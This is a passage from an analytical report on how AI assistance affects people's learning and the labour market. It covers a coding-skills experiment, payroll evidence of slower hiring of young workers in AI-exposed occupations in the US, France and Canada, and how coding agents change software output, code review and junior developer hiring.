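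Most other experiments are less encouraging. Cruces and colleagues followed their AI task with one that everybody did unaided, and education still affected how well people did on it. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote the next piece alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not after it was taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled learning experiments, people do better with AI, but their later unassisted ability is unchanged or lower, depending on how they used it.

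The most detailed of these experiments is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and a program that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

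Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Using AI saved about two minutes, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. The saving was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

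Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code and pasted the result | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
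| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People in the last three rows learned about as much as those who worked by hand, or more, and took no longer. Those who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who pasted in the AI's code. Participants could therefore use AI without learning less about the library, as long as they used it to explain the work as well as to do it.

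The groups are tiny, however, and participants chose their own approach. The two people who scored 86 percent may have been the most curious, and might have done just as well with a manual. Testing whether the approach itself protects learning would require assigning it at random. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. Commercial bias seems unlikely, though, because the result is awkward for Anthropic, which supported the research and sells coding tools.

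The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This is bad news for junior staff, who need that skill to catch AI's mistakes. The support staff at the software firm may have kept learning because they still handled each conversation themselves and could see what a good reply looked like, whereas a developer who pastes in a finished program can skip reading it.

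Shen and Tamkin's pilots also show that such experiments have become hard to run. In the first, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

### From output to jobs

None of these studies assigned a tool at random and then tracked who kept their job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study can't show effects on total employment or wages. They did find that fewer support staff left after the company introduced the AI assistant, mainly because newer workers stayed. This doesn't show that jobs became more secure, because people leave support jobs for many reasons. The work may have become more pleasant, as customers were politer and asked for a manager less often.

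A 15 percent gain in output per worker could still mean fewer jobs, even if every worker used the tool well. If the number of customers needing help stayed the same, the firm could handle them with 87 percent of its staff (1 ÷ 1.15). The gain may also be smaller for a whole firm than for one task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code led to considerably smaller gains in released software, because other steps still depended on people.

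Trials also tend to end before employers can adjust their staffing. In one Alibaba trial, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The trial lasted 17 days in August 2024. The day after it ended, the company began giving the agent to everyone, which left no comparison group.

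An abandoned experiment at Accenture could have supplied the missing evidence on whether using AI protects workers. According to *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar*, jsr6720's blog post about the paper by Cui and colleagues, Accenture abandoned the experiment after a large layoff affected 42 percent of the participants. Comparing layoffs among developers with and without the tool would have been a fairly direct test, provided that managers chose whom to lay off based partly on output.

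Noy and Zhang's study suggests how researchers could run such a test on purpose. Introducing people to ChatGPT raised their use of it two months later, when 42 percent had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the others. Researchers could also have recorded who later lost a job. But if using the tool halved a worker's yearly risk of job loss, from 10 percent to 5, the 15-point gap in use would make job losses in the two groups differ by only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take more than 20,000 people in each group, and Noy and Zhang had 453 in total.

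A large employer could get a clearer answer by withholding the tools from half its staff for a year or two. Few employers would agree to that now, and their staff probably wouldn't either, since METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI on even half their tasks.

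## Payroll and labour-force data on exposed occupations

The trials ended before employers could adjust their staffing, but payroll records capture those adjustments for millions of workers. Because AI was not assigned to occupations at random, anything else that happened to office workers after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later.

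### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied the firms that were in its records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into quintiles by the β scores that GPT-4 had given for *GPTs are GPTs*. They then counted the workers of each age in each quintile each month.

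Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

The study's headline figure, a 19 percent shortfall in employment, combines those two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 110, and 89 is about 19 percent less than that. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

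About half of the 19 percent gap is an actual fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, and the rest is growth that those jobs missed, so 19 percent is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The growth in less exposed jobs is also an imperfect comparison, because some of the people who filled them may have wanted exposed jobs. In the extreme case where all the growth came from such people, the comparison should be with zero growth, and the shortfall would be 11 percent.

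Older workers saw no comparable decline. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent, in line with less exposed jobs. But the cut-off at age 25 is less sharp than the main result suggests. In the sample of firms that goes back to 2021, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed quintile fell 7 points behind that in the least exposed quintile, a statistically significant gap. In a smaller set of firms that goes back to 2018, the gap for this age group was 5 points and not statistically significant.

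### Fewer hires, not more departures

A group of workers can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and each year 30 leave or grow too old to count as junior and the firm hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20 in a year when 25 leave or age out, it ends the year with 95 junior analysts, even though fewer people left the group than before.

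ADP payroll records show that both hiring and departures have slowed at all ages since 2022. Among young workers, departure rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the employment gap between the two groups came from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence that people who already have jobs are not being displaced, though if AI caused the slower hiring, that would also be a form of displacement.

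Almost everyone in the first count had also left the age group by the last one, since someone who was 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 in June 2026. The shortfall therefore mostly measures how hard it was for later graduates to get these jobs. It provides little evidence about what happened to the young workers who already had them when ChatGPT came out.

Pay has moved much less than employment. Starting salaries for young hires show no clear link to exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and this was true at all ages. ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some of the change in pay.

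### Automation use and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues next asked whether it matters to employment how people use AI in an occupation. Using Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, which separate automation from complementary use, they estimated the link between each type of use and employment while holding the other type and total use fixed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation use, and complementary use had no detectable link to growth. Among workers aged 41 to 49, complementary use was associated with growth about 2 points higher. The link with automation use weakens steadily with age, and both patterns hold in Anthropic's later data.

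This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is responsible, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates or pandemic schooling would hit the occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. It supports a more limited claim than the usual summary that complementary use protects jobs. Young workers got no measurable benefit from complementary use. The occupations with the lowest complementary shares also barely use Claude, so comparisons with them are partly between users and non-users. And the categories describe occupations rather than individual workers, so a junior programmer who uses AI only to understand code still belongs to an occupation where most use is automation.

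The split may reflect the kind of knowledge a job needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. They found that entry-level employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge matters more, and that experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. After they account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, the result for experienced workers remains but the entry-level result does not.

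### Education, earlier trends and interest rates

The study's weakest point is education. The next table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. Each row adds a control, so that the comparison is between occupations similar in that respect. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Control | Firms followed since 2018, points | Firms followed since 2021, points |
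|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for education halves the estimate in the main sample, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically significant. But that last estimate is too imprecise to confirm or refute the original figure, because it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3.

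Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. Young graduates may have had a hard few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic disrupting their studies. In that case, exposed occupations would have fallen behind anyway because they employ more graduates, and the estimate that controls for education is better. But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, from 9 to 18 points.

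It is hard to tell whether exposed occupations lost young workers because of AI or because of problems affecting graduates, since exposure and education overlap so much. No more than 35 percent of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations, so few occupations differ in only one of the two. The best evidence comes from occupations that employ few graduates. Among these, too, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which graduates' problems can't explain.

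Another difficulty is that employment in exposed occupations was already changing differently before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed quintile between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as the pandemic shut shops and restaurants while office staff worked from home. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of the fall erased the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level.

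Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic boom, it would have stopped once conditions were normal, whereas it continued for more than three years. This is a fair reply to the pandemic explanation, but a weaker one to the possibility that the decline comes from some other slow change already under way in 2022, such as the spread of remote work.

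Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, which led Iscenko and Millet to suspect that higher rates caused the fall in job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with an existing measure of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to rates. Occupations more exposed to AI tended to be less sensitive to rates, because construction and similar work is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for rates left the estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

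But the rate measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive credit hurt software firms and others that had relied on cheap borrowing. Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, used government records to get around some of these problems and found a 12.4 percent decline among workers aged 22 to 24. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that decline to interest rates, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Rates therefore probably explain some of the decline but not most of it.

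A general slump in hiring is a more serious rival explanation for the gap. When few people change jobs, newcomers suffer most because they depend on openings to find work. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so their newcomers are in their early twenties, the age group in which the gap appears. Meng and Chen also report similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

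Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation than the table suggests. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found the link in ADP's records. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data, which leaves it unresolved.

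### Whether the gap exists outside ADP's firms

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, factories, wholesalers and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. In ADP's data, young workers in the most exposed quintile fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed. In the survey, the gap was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

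The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. Almost all the disagreement is in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in unexposed ones. Part of this comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey to count immigrants. Even so, the 19 percent figure is better supported for young people seeking work in offices or banks than in schools or hospitals, and it shouldn't be read as a national figure.

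Estimates that compare exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm also became less stable after the researchers improved their data. These comparisons remove the effect of anything that touches a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Earlier versions of the study led with these estimates, which showed declines of 13 and then 16 percent. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that the estimates still show declines but depend more on choices in the analysis, which raises legitimate questions about how much of the decline AI caused.

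Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't, using résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work, since firms don't publish what software they use. According to a summary by AI World, junior hiring at adopting firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment continued to grow. Workers with middling educational backgrounds fared worst.

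This design ties the decline to firms that use AI, which the ADP study can't do because ADP hides firms' identities. But it introduces selection between firms, since those that advertised for AI integrators in 2023 were probably more technical than others, and technical firms had hired heavily in the pandemic. The decline also came early. Few firms could have reorganised junior work around ChatGPT within months of its release, though some may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Research on Danish workplaces did not find the decline concentrated where employers encouraged staff to use AI.

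*Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic study by Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers but some slowing in the hiring of people aged 22 to 25, according to *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026). Meng and Chen re-estimated the unemployment result and found that the unemployment gap between more and less exposed workers had widened by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from a narrowing of 0.15 to a widening of 0.58.

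These two findings are consistent because household surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job therefore doesn't count as an unemployed exposed worker, and one who takes a job in a café or goes back to college doesn't count as unemployed at all. Slower entry into exposed occupations could therefore continue for years with little effect on the unemployment rate of exposed workers.

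### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, found the same combination of fewer hires and fewer departures. It used administrative records of people joining and leaving firms and a survey of firms' AI use by the Banque de France, the central bank. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's figures for workers aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts, comparing March 2026 with November 2022.

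| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts that ended | −23% | −6% |

In France, employers sign about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts with young people in exposed occupations each year. The number of jobs lost is smaller, because a fall in departures offsets much of the drop in hiring. The 28 percent figure can't be compared with ADP's 19 percent, because it counts contracts signed and ADP's counts people employed. Firms that report heavy use of AI have not had significantly different total employment from other firms, so the change in France was mostly in turnover. When fewer people leave their jobs, fewer vacancies open up for those trying to get in.

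The French researchers had a language model rate the exposure of tasks from the national employment agency's list of occupations, taking into account how much expertise and physical presence each task needs. Translators, interpreters, journalists and word-processing operators were rated among the most exposed, which is similar office work to that picked out by the American ratings. The agreement is some evidence because French employment law is different, and the American tax change that made deductions for software development less generous from 2022 can't have slowed hiring in France. The comparison is less help in ruling out the rise in interest rates after the pandemic, which also reached France.

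In Canada the evidence is more mixed. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or the trade dispute with the United States. A Statistics Canada study of youth hiring from November 2026 suggests that young people are finding it harder to get work but that AI is not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame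 for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

By contrast, research at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have found it increasingly hard to get work in highly exposed occupations, while people lose or leave jobs at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed ones. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish AI as the only cause. They date the rise in risk from 2019, so some of it may predate the tools.

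The Canadian studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different groups. Statistics Canada's January study counted everyone in work, a number that changes slowly when few people leave their jobs. The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people, who are affected at once when openings are scarce. But Canada also has a youth employment problem that AI can hardly explain. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that weak hiring caused more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment, and that the problem is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 percent by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops, kitchens and warehouses, where AI exposure is low. Blaming AI for young Canadian graduates' difficulties doesn't explain why teenagers, who don't compete for office jobs, are doing even worse.

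### How large an effect the null results can rule out

Several American studies of workers of all ages have found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. This may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the data are too noisy to detect one. Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect could go undetected because of the noise.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. An hour of use therefore saves a little over a third of an hour, or 0.36 hours in the first comparison. A benchmark called full conversion assumes that employers turn all of the saved time into lower employment. Under that assumption, employment would fall by about 3.6 percent in an occupation that uses AI for 10 percent of its hours.

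They then re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, which had found no clear effect. The survey data are consistent with a response of up to 0.39, so employment in that occupation could have fallen by as much as 3.9 percent without the study detecting it. That limit is above the full-conversion benchmark of 0.36, so the null result doesn't rule out full conversion. Nor does a second study, by Chandar, for which the limit was 0.45 and the benchmark 0.35.

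The government's employment statistics for 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025 are also too imprecise to rule out full conversion. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another grew by an estimated 0.7 percent less, with an interval from 2.2 percent less to 0.8 percent more. Under full conversion it would have grown 1.2 to 1.4 percent less, which is well inside the interval. Ruling that out would require a standard error at most half as large.

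These calculations depend on AI use rising in proportion to exposure scores. Across broad groups of occupations, AI use seems to rise much less steeply. If so, exposed and unexposed workers differ less in AI use than assumed, and the null results rule out even less. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results, and the hours saved are workers' own estimates, which were unreliable in METR's trials.

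Even if employers turned the entire saving of about 2 percent of hours into job cuts, total employment would fall by only about 2 percent over several years, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The null results rule out a collapse in exposed occupations, but not modest job losses. An average over all ages can also hide a change that affects mostly the youngest tenth of the workforce.

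### What the data imply for workers who learn the tools

None of these studies records who can use AI. ADP's payroll records include a worker's age, job and salary, but not whether she has learned tools such as Claude Code. For the same number of young programmers hired, the counts would be identical whether employers chose only those who had learned the tools or chose at random. The data are therefore evidence about AI's effect on an occupation as a whole, but not about whether learning the tools helps a worker relative to others in that occupation.

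The ADP study's closest test of whether learning the tools protects workers is a comparison of American states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed quintile of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest. If widespread skill with the tools preserved entry-level jobs, one would expect the opposite. The evidence is weak, though, because heavy-use states probably also have more technology firms, which have had their own reasons to hire less.

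Figures on departures are a better test of the popular slogan that people who use AI will take the jobs of colleagues who don't. If that were happening, exposed occupations should have seen more people leave, even if the total number of jobs stayed the same. Among young American workers, departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. In France they fell considerably more in exposed jobs. There is thus little sign of large-scale replacement up to mid-2026. However, departures include resignations, and a fall in resignations could be hiding a rise in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

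When firms hire fewer people, the usual advice to learn AI tools does little to help those who miss out on jobs. A 45-year-old bookkeeper whose firm brings in AI can learn it during working hours, on accounts she already understands and with colleagues to ask. A graduate who can't find a job can learn the same software at home, but not how a firm's customers behave or which figures in its accounts tend to be wrong.

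## Software developers in work records, employment data and job postings

Software developers have taken up AI tools faster than almost any other occupation, so effects on jobs should appear early among them. Their work is also unusually well documented, because most teams keep their code on platforms such as GitHub, which record who saved or reviewed each change and when. Researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product and compare it with how many developers firms employ.

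### More code, but little more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, project tasks, meetings and use of AI tools, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had adopted them with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They estimated the effects of coding assistants and agents separately.

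| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise (could be chance) | Small rise (could be chance), at most 12% |
| Everyone the firm employs | No clear change | No clear change, a fall of at most 2.9% |
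| Engineers | No clear change | No clear change, a fall of at most 13.8% |

A task counts as finished only when its code is in use. Firms might have been finishing the same number of larger tasks, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. So with agents, firms produced 30 percent more code but finished at most 12 percent more work.

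The employment results do not rule out substantial job losses among engineers. The 2.9 percent limit on the fall in employment applies to all staff, including salespeople and accountants. If engineers made up a fifth of a firm's staff and bore all the cuts, a fall of that size would eliminate 14.5 percent of their jobs. The direct estimate for engineers also allows for a loss of about one job in seven. Agents became common only in 2025, so most firms had little time to change their staffing before the records end.

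### The review bottleneck

Another developer normally reviews new code before it goes live. After firms adopted agents, these reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review limits how much of the extra code becomes finished software.

Suppose a team of ten engineers works 400 hours a week, and each pull request takes 3 hours to write and 1 hour to review. They finish 100 a week. An agent then cuts the writing to 2 hours, but its code is harder to check, so reviews take 1.5 hours. Each pull request now takes 3.5 hours, and the team finishes 114 a week. Writing is 50 percent faster, but output rises only 14 percent, and reviews take up 43 percent of the team's time instead of 25 percent.

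The example assumes that any engineer can review any change. If only three of the ten know the system well enough, together they have 120 hours a week, enough for 80 reviews. The team must then finish fewer pull requests than it did before AI or merge some without review.

Other records also show code growing faster than finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that three generations of AI tools together raised commits (saved code changes) by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. CircleCI, whose software builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million runs. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that runs rose by 59 percent overall but fell by 7 percent on the median team's main branch, the version of the code that feeds the finished product. *AI-generated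 changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams surveyed by the toolmaker JetBrains also described pressure on code reviews.

A firm can also get around the review bottleneck by having people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their number of merged pull requests. They reached that target ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix did not rise.

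This result weakens the case that human review is a lasting source of job security, because the company used much less of it and saw no rise in errors. But its error measures catch only faults that surface fairly soon, and they don't show whether anyone still understands the code, a point practitioners disagree on. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on engineering blogs and Reddit threads, concludes that reviewers' expertise and the way a team organises review determine whether agents help or harm its software. This theory is built from opinions and still needs testing.

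### Which skills become scarce

When AI writes the code, the scarce skills are deciding what to build, dividing it into pieces an agent can finish, knowing how the parts of a large system depend on one another, and recognising code that looks right but isn't. Developers' use of AI fits this. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that 67 percent use AI to generate code in areas they already know, but only 20 percent use it to release, run or repair live systems.

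In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48 percent of respondents said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, and 6.6 percent said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. How easily developers can verify the output depends on what they already know.

These skills may not stay scarce. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that researchers expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves. The company that doubled its output had already automated much of its reviewing.

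### Whom firms hire after adopting the tools

If directing and checking AI are scarce skills, firms that adopt the tools should hire relatively more people with those skills. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, tested this with 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of US programmers. All of them were GitHub customers before the business version of GitHub Copilot came out in January 2023, and each had set the date of its next GitHub contract review before Copilot existed. Large companies find it easier to buy new software at such a review, because it brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve the purchase. The review dates therefore affected when a firm adopted Copilot but were otherwise probably unrelated to its hiring plans.

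Twelve months after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms whose review had not yet come, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. The hiring difference is statistically significant, though not by much. Since the review prompted only about a fifth of firms to adopt Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon put it at 29 percent fewer hires a quarter, but that estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 61 percent fewer to 9 percent more.

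Departures did not rise, and technical headcount barely changed. The average firm had 823 technical workers and made about 16 fewer hires over the year, which would shrink its technical staff by about 2 percent. This is one reason Chen and Stratton could see no clear change in employment even if firms were hiring less.

Most of the fall was in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Hiring of experienced software engineers fell by an estimated 15 percent, which could be due to chance. Junior hiring held up in technical jobs with less coding, such as cybersecurity and systems engineering.

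Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. After the contract review, new hires at this level had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. External hires fell by about 13 percent, but internal hires did not fall, which suggests that knowledge of a firm's own systems became more valuable.

Novices gained most from AI in the customer support study that Raymond co-wrote, but in software, novices' gains did not lead firms to hire more of them. One explanation is that junior coding tasks are easy to separate, because a manager can specify, hand over and check each one individually. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from design decisions and dealing with other teams.

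Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions, so they provide little evidence about agents. Managers may also have cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do, in which case they could increase it again if AI disappoints them.

### Developer employment by age, in total and in pay

The ADP payroll records show a similar split by age. In the August 2025 edition of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, so the exact figure may have changed. The gap between exposed and unexposed young workers remains when they leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so developers alone do not account for it.

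Total developer employment has not collapsed. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000. But 2021 was early in a hiring boom, so employment could have fallen since 2022 and still be above its 2021 level. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, found that advertised pay for software jobs rose by 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025.

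### The recovery in job postings

Indeed's index of US software postings, which sets February 2020 at 100, was 66 on 7 February 2025 and 72 on 1 May 2026, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Indeed Hiring Lab calculates that software postings have risen by almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while all postings fell by 7 percent. In June 2026, software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

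Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37 percent, with some overlap between the two groups. Indeed Hiring Lab interprets this as growing demand for experienced developers who can work with AI. The change looks less dramatic in the next table, which uses its figures.

| Level | Share of all US postings, 2026 | Share of software postings, early 2026 | Change in share of tech postings, 2019 to 2025 |
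|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 14% | 69.3% | +9 points |
| Mid-level | 40% | about 26% | −7.7 points |
| Entry-level | 46% | 4.5% | just over −1 point |

Senior roles make up 69 percent of software postings and 71 percent of the new ones, so the recovery has hardly changed the mix. Most of the shift toward senior roles happened before the recovery, and mid-level jobs lost the most share. Employers typically ask for two to four years' experience for mid-level jobs (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), so the shift also affects developers who have already had a first job.

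Job postings, however, are a poor guide to how many juniors firms hire. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, junior workers made up 57 percent of hires in coding-heavy roles before Copilot, far above the entry-level share of postings. The two sources define junior differently, and large firms probably recruit many graduates through internships and university visits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

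### The hiring boom, interest rates and outsourcing

The most obvious alternative to the claim that AI has shifted demand toward experienced developers is that firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped hiring. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, partly blames overstaffing in that period for the slow market. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of technical staff during 2021 and began to fall in March 2022, ten months before firms could buy Copilot. Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, the overall hiring rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024.

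Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring fell by 29 percent, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm each quarter. Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of that Copilot explains under three assumptions:

- If each firm's hiring fell by only the average effect of reaching a contract review, Copilot explains 10 percent of the decline.
- If Copilot reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of the review, it explains 19 percent.
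- If all adopters cut hiring as much as those firms did, it explains 51 percent.

At least half of the slump therefore probably had other causes. Early adopters had also hired more before Copilot came out, so in a simple comparison with other firms, the end of a hiring boom can look like an effect of AI. Chen and Stratton's design calls for caution for the same reason, because it relies on early and late adopters otherwise following similar paths.

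Interest rates began to rise in the same month that technical hiring started to fall, so they probably also contributed to the slump. But they explain less well when firms' hiring fell and which jobs were affected. Firms faced the same rates whether their contract review came early or late, yet technical hiring fell after the review. It did not fall after reviews that came before Copilot's launch, and hiring of accountants did not fall after the later reviews. Weak job markets usually hurt junior workers in general, but here the drop was in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding.

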